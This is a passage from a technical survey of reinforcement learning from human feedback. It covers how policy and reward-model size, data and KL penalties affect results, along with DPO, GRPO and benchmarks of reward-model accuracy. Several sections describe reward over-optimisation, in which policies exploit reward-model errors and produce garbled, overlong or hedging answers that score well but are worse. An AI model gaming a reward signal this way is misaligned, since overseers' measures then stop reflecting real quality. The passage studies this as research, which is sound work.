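All of these policies learned from the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, but the larger ones improved more over GPT-3. Without the pretraining mix, the improvement was 33 points for the smallest policy and 50 for the largest. Larger policies evidently benefited more from the same feedback, even when the reward model was much smaller than the policy.

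InstructGPT still made strange mistakes. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that the sock might help the brain out of its altered state, though it added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. The team thought that the training prompts had contained too few false premises. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 had said that pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed the factors involved. The contractors' instructions encouraged them to reward humility, and the reward model probably learned to favour hedging in general.

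The instructions also put helpfulness above truthfulness while contractors were labelling the training data. This order changed only for the final evaluation, so training rewarded truth less directly than the tests measured it.

### What coherence contributes

Before fine-tuning, the GPT-3 models already wrote much more fluently than GPT-2, which probably made the labels more useful. If one of two answers is garbled, a labeller will reject it whatever it says, and the reward model learns only that people dislike garbled text. Once both answers are readable, the choice can depend on their content. The summary results fit this account, since coverage improved more than readability. But Stiennon and colleagues did not collect separate labels on fluent and clumsy samples, so they could not measure how much fluency helped.

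The policy inherits its fluency from the starting model, so reward training does not have to teach a large model to write. The KL penalty helps preserve that fluency, because gibberish is very improbable under the starting model. If the policy makes each token in a 50-token answer a thousand times likelier than it was under the starting model, the penalty is 6.9β per token. At β = 0.05, that is about 0.35 points per token, or around 17 points for the whole answer.

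The penalty can still fail if the reward model's mistakes are large enough. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated the Reddit experiments with openly available models called Pythia. Two runs of their 1-billion-parameter model reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. At their β of 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, yet both runs ended with a higher total reward than the others. The summaries from these two runs had recognisable content but ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Another language model, GPT-3.5, preferred them to the human-written summaries less than 20% of the time.

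The required penalty strength seems to vary. Ouyang and colleagues got their best results with β between 0.01 and 0.02, and poor results at 0 and 2. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used only 0.001 and suspected that even this was unnecessary. Their divergences usually stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely reached a tenth of a point. The smaller models were harder to keep stable, which might mean that larger models need a weaker penalty. However, nearly all the comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models' text was less similar to the reward model's training data.

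Larger models are usually also more coherent, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and coherence. Keeping the size fixed and varying the amount of pretraining can help separate them. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) did this with a 1-billion-parameter model, starting reinforcement learning from checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining and rewarding correct answers to school mathematics problems. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems the model solved from about 2% to about 18%. But results from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens were unreliable, and some runs with a different random seed did not improve at all. The best quick test of whether training would succeed was pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This makes sense because a reward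 can't strengthen a correct answer that the model never produces.

More supervised training before reinforcement learning does not always help. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning from a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes through its supervised training data, and only the run that started after 8 passes trained successfully. After one pass, the model called its tools often but used them badly, and the reward reinforced this habit. After 16 passes, it had begun copying the noise in its teacher's examples and was more likely to produce very improbable tokens, which made training unstable.

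Neither experiment measured coherence, and both rewarded correct answers to problems instead of using human preferences. But they show that a model's training history can determine whether reinforcement learning works, even when its size stays the same. Some of the apparent effect of size in the GPT-3 experiments could therefore come from better pretraining.

### Whether larger policies gain more

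In early work at Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021) found that even modest interventions to make models more helpful and honest brought greater benefits as the models grew. Bai and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on people's choices between two replies in a conversation. People asking for help picked the more helpful reply, while those trying to provoke harmful answers picked the more harmful one, which the training treated as worse.

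The small models did worse on ordinary language tests after training. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved when the prompt contained no solved examples and stayed about level when it did. This suggests that training mainly helped them understand what a question was asking for, which the examples would otherwise have shown. Among models already trained on code, the small ones also did worse on programming tests and the large ones did better, even though the labellers had seen almost no code. The gain was modest, and giving the untuned model a good prompt worked slightly better.

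TriviaQA, the language test closest to measuring plain factual recall, was the only one on which the large models did not improve. They did improve on TruthfulQA, and larger models improved more. Reward training may thus have helped the large models avoid popular misconceptions without helping them recall facts. Bai and colleagues had told labellers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect human feedback to be the best way to make models honest.

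It is also unclear how much of the small models' loss was due to their size, since the comparisons came from conversations with much larger models. Bai and colleagues acknowledged this but warned that safety research done only on small models could reach the wrong conclusions about large ones. For example, the claim that reward training damages general ability would have looked well supported to anyone who tested only models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

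Their project also tested fresh human labels on a large model, updating the models roughly every week and collecting new comparisons on the latest versions. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, people clearly preferred the policy trained partly on these newer comparisons to one trained only on the original set. Online collection therefore helps with human labellers as well as simulated ones.

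Huang and colleagues also found that size helps with summarising. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's published comparisons, using four random seeds for each size and the same learning rate throughout. Win rates against human-written summaries rose with size, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 65%, because GPT-3.5 judged the summaries rather than people. But the trend shows that OpenAI's result was not peculiar to its own models or code.

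#### Evidence that the gain shrinks

By contrast, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger policies (the models being trained) gained less. They used Zhipu AI's GLM models, with 9 billion, about 32 billion and about 200 billion parameters. Their reward models learned from both human preferences and right-or-wrong labels on solutions to mathematics and programming problems. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three tests of mathematics, programming and science fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

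The gain also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the reward model being too small for the largest policy can't be the only reason. Extra training didn't help much either. The reward kept rising as the policy trained on more prompts, but most of the improvement on the tests came early. Hou and colleagues suspected that errors in the reward model were limiting the policies.

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests, because the gain that shrank was on reasoning tests, not in people's preferences. A chat model can become much more useful without solving more hard science problems. Similarly, a 9-billion-parameter policy did better on reasoning with a larger reward model, but better on a test of general chat with a smaller one.

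#### Correctness rewards at different sizes

A correctness reward, which checks an answer against a known solution, removes the learned reward model and its errors. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used one to train Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. If L is the share of test problems a model gets wrong, N its size and X the amount of training data or computation, their results closely fit

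log L = −k(N) log X + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

E(N) reflects where the model starts, and k(N) reflects how quickly it learns. Doubling X multiplies the error rate by 2^(−k), so for illustrative values of k = 0.1 and k = 0.2, the error rate falls by about 7% and 13%, respectively. K_max is the limit that k approaches as models grow, and N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half that limit.

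Larger models learned faster, but the advantage flattened out beyond 32 billion parameters. With a fixed amount of computation, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The largest Llama model scored about 50% on the test problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen model.

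This doesn't necessarily contradict Hou and colleagues. They measured how many percentage points a model gained, while Tan and colleagues measured the proportion of its errors that training removed. If training removes a fifth of a model's errors, a model that starts with 60% of its answers wrong gains 12 points, and one that starts with 30% wrong gains 6. A large model can therefore learn as efficiently as a small one and still gain fewer points, because it had fewer errors to correct.

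TruthfulQA offers a rough check on this explanation because GPT-3's starting score was low at every size. The larger models had as much to correct as the smaller ones, and they gained more. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also supports the explanation. Reinforcement learning added little when pretraining had already covered most of the skills a problem needed. It added most when the model had seen some difficult problems but not many, raising pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems much harder than those in pretraining. A shrinking gain can therefore mean that the base model was already good, not that reinforcement learning has stopped working.

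However, Tan and colleagues found faster learning only in mathematics. Programming and science scores rose slightly, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. It would be risky to assume that a large model trained this way also becomes more accurate about facts.

### How large models are trained now

Developers now do more after pretraining than one round of preference training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stage called mid-training, in which a model typically reads another 100 to 500 billion tokens of carefully chosen text with extra mathematics, science and code. This stage also extends the context length to between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Its main purpose is to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, by getting it to check answers, backtrack and split problems into parts often enough for a reward to strengthen these habits.

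Reinforcement learning then does much of the work of improving reasoning, often with correctness rewards. Tan and colleagues used a popular algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training favours or discourages it, is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

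If one of eight answers is correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. GRPO also doesn't need the separate network that PPO uses to predict rewards, which saves memory. Hou and colleagues found that the two algorithms performed about equally well in their experiments.

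The need for some correct answers helps explain why mid-training matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that the OctoThinker study applied the same GRPO recipe to Qwen and Llama base models. Qwen, whose mid-training had included a lot of reasoning, improved strongly, while Llama did not improve at all. Tan and colleagues did train Llama models successfully, possibly because those models had already learned to follow instructions.

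Preference comparisons are still in use, but not always with a separate reward model. PPO can require three or four models in memory at once, and many developers have turned to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Hou and colleagues note that Meta used it for Llama 3. DPO relies on the formula for the ideal policy, π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving that for the reward gives

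r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the reward model's loss compares two answers. What remains is a loss for the policy alone:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x)))

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model ρ. The policy in effect becomes its own reward model. Large models therefore take less compute to train, but the labels still record only which answer people preferred.

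## How the reward model's accuracy depends on size and data

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the labeller preferred. Random guessing between two answers gets 50%.

No reward model can reach 100% accuracy, because labellers disagree. Stiennon and colleagues found that two labellers picked the same summary 72% of the time in the Reddit summary data. The researchers themselves agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed.

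How far this limits accuracy depends on where the disagreement lies. Suppose every pair is equally contentious, and each labeller picks the more popular summary with probability p. Two labellers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 0.72 when p is about 0.83. A reward model that always picked the more popular summary would be right 83% of the time. But suppose instead that labellers are unanimous on 44% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 56%. They still agree 72% of the time, and now even the best possible reward model is right only 72% of the time. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs puts the ceiling somewhere between 72% and 83%.

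A reward model can agree with labellers more often than they agree with each other, because it learns from many people and can average out their differences. On pairs of summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched a labeller's choice 71% of the time, while two labellers matched each other 69% of the time. A vote among several other labellers matched a labeller's choice 74% of the time.

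Accuracy also depends on which answers are compared. When both summaries came from the reward-trained policy, labellers agreed only about 60% of the time and the same reward model's accuracy was 62%. Two good summaries are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one, so a fall in accuracy during a project doesn't necessarily mean the reward model has got worse.

### Seven sizes of reward model

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8. Doubling a model's size therefore improved accuracy roughly as much as tripling the data.

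More labels helped, even poor ones. The team tried leaving out the choices that labellers were least sure of, and those from labellers who agreed least with others, but neither improved accuracy. Collecting three labels per pair and taking the majority raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one so that it could cover more pairs.

These slopes give a rough forecast for a move from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Going from 774 million to 175 billion parameters is about 7.8 doublings, so the predicted gain is

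1.8 × log₂(175,000 / 774) ≈ 14 points

Getting the same gain from data alone would take nearly 13 doublings, or about 450 million comparisons in place of 64,000.

The forecast can't hold for long. Starting from the 6.7-billion-parameter model's 71%, the straight line gives 65% for a reward model of GPT-2's size and 79% for one of GPT-3's size. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach on those pairs is between about 74%, based on the vote among labellers, and about 80%, based on their 69% agreement. One more doubling would take the line past that upper limit. Accuracy must level off before then, so the last few doublings on the way to 175 billion parameters would probably add much less than 1.8 points each. The slopes also come from a single task and from models no larger than 13 billion parameters.

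### What the reward models responded to

Accuracy alone doesn't show why a reward model prefers one answer, so Stiennon and colleagues built pairs in which one summary was clearly worse in a known way. In one test, they swapped people's roles so that the summary attributed one person's actions to another. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original 92.9% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one 97.2%. The two versions contain almost the same words, so the reward models must have learned something about who did what.

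In another test, labellers improved summaries with as few changes as possible. The reward models preferred the improved version 79.4% and 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of labellers. One edit corrected a summary in which the writer no longer liked a girl, when in fact the writer still did. The larger model scored the corrected version 0.64 points higher, which by the logistic formula means only a 65% chance that a labeller would prefer it, even though the edit reversed the summary's meaning.

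Both reward models favoured longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger model preferred the edit 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. When the improvement made the summary longer, the model preferred it about as often as people did. On news articles, the larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as labellers agreed with each other, but always choosing the longer summary would have matched their choices 62.4% of the time.

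The larger reward model did better than the smaller one on some tests and worse on others. Given a post's title and the same title repeated twice, the smaller model scored the single title higher 85% of the time and the larger one 58%. The larger model did better on posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of these posts, the smaller model scored the version with the needless question higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one a quarter of the time. Many posts on other Reddit forums do ask for advice, so the smaller model may have learned to reward the question wherever it appeared.

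Swapped roles and reversed meanings are closed-domain errors, which a reward model can detect by comparing the summary with the post, so none of these tests required knowledge of the world.

### A small reward model for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained even the largest InstructGPT policy against a 6-billion-parameter reward model, although they found that a larger one might predict labellers' choices better. Reward models with 175 billion parameters were unstable to train. Using one would also have required a second network of that size, because the network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward starts as a copy of the reward model. The 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably at a wide range of learning rates and, in early experiments, produced policies that were just as good.

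A reward model can usefully grade a model nearly thirty times its size. It only has to rank answers, not write them, and many of the differences labellers cared about, such as whether an answer followed the instructions, are probably easy for a small model to detect. But if a large policy has factual knowledge that its reward model lacks, the reward model has no direct way to identify the correct answer, and may judge answers by how confident or complete they sound.

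The team also tested whether its reward models had learned only the tastes of particular labellers. It divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out. The reward models predicted the choices of unseen labellers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose comparisons they had trained on. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted an unseen labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would have. Most of what the reward models learned was evidently shared taste. This is more reassuring about personal quirks than about truth, because labellers can also share misconceptions.

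### Learning from comparisons or from good examples

Askell and colleagues compared reward models with supervised fine-tuning at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models learned to imitate only the better answer in each pair, and ranked new answers by the probability they assigned to each.

Learning from comparisons was much more accurate than imitation on tasks where quality was a matter of degree, such as writing summaries, and its advantage often grew with model size. On tasks with a right and a wrong answer, the two approaches performed about equally well at every size. For the main test of this kind, the researchers took about 500,000 Python functions from public code, had models write new versions, and ran tests to see which versions worked. A model trained to tell working code from broken code was hardly better at picking out a working version than one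 trained only to imitate working code.

A factual answer is usually right or wrong, so this result suggests that the gains on summaries may not carry over to facts. It isn't conclusive, because the models had already read a great deal of Python, which made imitation unusually strong. Askell and colleagues point to an experiment on mathematics problems, with far less data, in which a model trained to recognise correct solutions benefited more from extra data than one trained to imitate them.

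The same project found a limit to the differences its labellers noticed, and a larger reward model can't make up for the ones they miss. Crowdworkers compared conversations with models of different sizes, and their ratings rose steadily from 197 million to 13 billion parameters but barely changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the workers' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

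### Fifteen million forum votes

Careful labelling is expensive, so Askell and colleagues also trained reward models on votes from public forums before training them on the labellers' comparisons. The models then learned more from small sets of comparisons, although with only 500 pairs, only models above about a billion parameters benefited. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) scaled this up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters to predict the votes.

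In trials with 800,000 pairs from each source, Stack Exchange votes produced better reward models than votes from Reddit or Quora. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone worked almost as well as pairs from the whole network, even on tests of everyday conversation. People go to Stack Exchange for answers that work, so its votes may reflect correctness more closely than Reddit's do.

Wang and colleagues measured the reward-model loss on twelve sets of comparisons from other sources. Three patterns emerged.

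- **Flawed answers.** Some pairs contained an answer with an inserted factual error, or one that was well written but off topic or incomplete. The loss fell steadily with more training at all three sizes, roughly as a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same proportion.
- **Objective answers.** Other pairs set a correct answer against an incorrect one, on programming, mathematics, following exact instructions, and difficult knowledge questions. The smallest model improved on none of these. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the hardest, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to look up. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them.
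- **Subjective preferences.** On choices made by chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4, more training soon stopped helping at every size, and sometimes hurt. The 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one.

Style explains part of the third pattern. Early in training, the reward models relied heavily on length. They were right on 82% of pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which voters had preferred the shorter one. This reliance weakened with more data and larger models. Many chatbot users like long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that relies less on style predicts their choices less accurately. After Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the largest model predicted human choices better than the middle one, but more forum data still didn't help.

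They then fine-tuned the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models on ordinary preference datasets, with and without the forum training. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on the largest dataset, which has about 800,000 comparisons. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects. Guessing would score 50% on every row.

| Pairs that test | 7B | 7B with forum training | 72B | 72B with forum training |
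|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.0% | 70.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 57.6% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Inserted factual errors | 82.2% | 82.6% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Chatbot users' preferences | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Without the forum training, the tenfold increase in size improved the reward model's accuracy at recognising correct answers on MMLU-Pro by 11 points, but its accuracy at predicting users' preferences by only 2. Forum training made a bigger difference when labelled data was scarce. With only 7,000 comparisons, it raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 70% to 75%.

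### What this means for factual tasks

Disagreement among people limits how accurately a reward model can predict preferences, but on questions with known answers, a model with enough knowledge could in principle be right every time. Larger models can therefore keep getting better at judging facts after they have stopped getting better at predicting preferences. The knowledge probably comes mostly from pretraining, since votes on programming and mathematics answers can hardly teach a model graduate-level biology. Training on comparisons can teach a reward model to use what it learned in pretraining to favour correct answers, but a small model often lacks the knowledge and instead learns to rely on features such as length or tone. This may be why the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on GPQA with more training.

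On GPQA, even the best of the four reward models in the table, with 72 billion parameters, preferred a wrong answer more than a third of the time. During reinforcement learning, errors this frequent would make many false answers more likely.

Fine-tuning on preference data can also make a reward model worse at detecting factual errors. Wang and colleagues' models detected around 90% of inserted factual errors after the forum training alone, but between 79% and 85% after further fine-tuning on the preference datasets. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts simple skills of this kind. Another possibility is that the people and models who supplied the preferences sometimes missed or disregarded such errors.

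### Testing reward models on facts

An overall accuracy score would hide most of these differences, and newer benchmarks report factual correctness separately. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. For each question, the reward model has to pick the only accurate answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Some wrong answers contain mistakes a language model made naturally, and others come from models told to insert subtle errors.

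Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models from Meta's Llama 3.1. The best 8-billion-parameter version scored 74.3% on these questions and the best 70-billion-parameter version scored 81.3%, a gain of just over 2 points per doubling of model size. Reward models for summaries showed a similar gain per doubling in 2020, though on a very different test.

But data can matter more than size. The highest-scoring model in the benchmark's overall ranking had only 8 billion parameters, and it got 84.6% on the factual questions, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter model. It is one of the small reward models that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained on 26 million selected comparisons. An earlier Skywork reward model, also built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scored only 69.9%. Better training therefore added about 15 points at the same size, twice what Malik and colleagues gained by moving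 from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Within the new Skywork series, scores still rose at each step from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

These scores look much better than those on GPQA, mainly because the questions are easier. They also depend on how the benchmark's answers were labeled. Two language models judged each answer independently, and Malik and colleagues kept only the answers on which both agreed, with spot checks by people. A false answer that both models judged accurate would be labeled accurate, and a reward model that made the same mistake would get credit for it.

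By 2026, researchers normally tested reward models on both preference and correctness. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, evaluates its models on RewardBench 2, on separate sets of human preferences and objectively correct answers, and on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers chosen to test factual and logical correctness.

According to Wang and colleagues, developers also increasingly check factual claims by looking up evidence instead of relying on the reward model alone. Since correctness rewards cover mathematics and code, the learned reward model is left mainly to score qualities that have no right answer.

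## How far a policy can be trained before the reward model misleads it

A reward model's mistakes matter more as training goes on. At first, the policy writes answers similar to those the labellers compared, and the higher-scoring ones are better on average. But training raises the probability of any answer that scores well, including those that do so only because of the reward model's mistakes. As real improvements run out, these mistakes account for more of the rise in score, and eventually the answers get worse while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

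### Summaries trained too far

Stiennon and colleagues measured this in 2020 with an early version of their reward model for Reddit summaries. They trained a series of policies with different KL penalties, so that some moved much further than others from the supervised model, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with light training, but labellers liked them less as training went further, even though the reward model predicted the opposite. By the end, the reward model was anti-correlated with human preference, so it tended to give higher scores to summaries people liked less.

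The over-optimised summaries had become very strange. In one post, a tenant complained that the landlord had not repaired a broken fridge for a month. The summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with swearing and "pls halp". Summaries of posts about a roommate's rent and a secretive girlfriend used many of the same phrases. The policy had reached a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model. Over the 48-token length limit, that makes each token typically about 180 times as likely as under the supervised model. In the 2019 happiness experiment, the factor was about 1.5.

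Optimizing for a fixed formula such as ROUGE has the same problem. When the team generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they used a reward model's scores to choose.

### A model in place of the labellers

Measuring these curves precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They did not use the gold scores in this optimisation, so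 they could use them to check whether the answers were improving.

The team optimised with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but selecting answers shifts their distribution away from the policy's by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

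If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score, the results closely fit

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Their values differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula because it fitted best, but it probably fails for very small d because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

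Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. Picking the best of about 6 answers gives d = 1 and a gain of 0.8, and picking the best of about 150 gives d = 2 and a gain of 1.2. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls back to 1.2 at 22,000. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers, so best-of-n sampling over-optimises slowly.

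In reinforcement learning, if α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gain is 1.29 at a KL divergence of 16 and peaks at 1.48 at a divergence of about 55. It then falls to 0.88 at 225 and to zero at about 400. The proxy's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence, so a team watching only that score would miss the peak.

PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. The methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy score. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human judges rated summaries from the two methods about equally when their average reward was the same.

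### Why quality falls

Random errors in the proxy would not be enough to make quality fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. An answer with a high proxy score then probably owes part of it to luck. The share of any gain in proxy score that is real is

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, only half of the gain in the proxy score is real, but the gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does.

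The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the text the proxy learned from. The bias towards length is a simple example, because a proxy can keep rewarding longer answers after extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments on InstructGPT's tasks, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

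### What moves the peak

Policies could be optimised further against larger proxies and reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was the same for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxies grew. Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak. In the example above, cutting β from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 55 to about 106 and raises the peak gain by a quarter.

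Training proxy reward models on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, even if one reached that loss through a larger model and the other through more data.

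The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one, which makes sense because its answers were better to begin with. More surprisingly, both policies reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The researchers tested only these two sizes, though they got similar results with a much larger proxy. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, and worked much like stopping early.

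The formula also suggests why fresh labels help. Suppose a team covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new proxy on the latest answers before each one. Adding up the gains gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k more than before. At the peak in the example, four rounds would add about 2.05 to a gain of 1.48. That is surely too optimistic, because it assumes that α and β never change and that the distances simply add up, and the formula breaks down when each round is short. But the direction agrees with Bai and colleagues' test of fresh human labels.

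### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. They assumed that the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K can then gain at most

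σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to any one prompt. The reasoning behind the second limit is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. At best, the labels let the policy pick the best of those, and the best of n random draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above the average. The limit from K has a similar form because picking the best of n answers costs a KL divergence of about log n.

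This limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. The KL divergence worth using also grows with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 to it.

To test the law, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded its highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so these results hardly distinguish the two logarithmic forms. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise. The pattern also held when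 random noise changed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

The law describes how high the peak can be but not how quality falls afterwards. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training a policy. This uses much less KL divergence than PPO, so their rule for K can't be applied directly to a PPO run. Still, the slow improvement from more data matches the slow rise in reward-model accuracy as comparisons are added.

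### Accurate judges can train worse policies

Many newer reward models are generative, meaning that a language model reads two answers and writes a verdict, sometimes after reasoning about them. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested such judges on creative writing. Their gold standard, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes for Reddit stories, labelled pairs of stories for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Thinking" judges reasoned before each verdict and learned through reinforcement learning, while "answer-only" judges gave the verdict immediately and learned by imitation.

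Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than answer-only judges at every size. But when the judges were used to train policies with DPO on fresh pairs of stories, answer-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Among thinking judges, an intermediate version that agreed with the gold model 79% of the time produced a stronger policy than a later version that agreed 82% of the time.

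One run with a thinking judge shows over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. Based on the gold ratings, the step-320 policy would win about 85% of comparisons with the step-460 policy.

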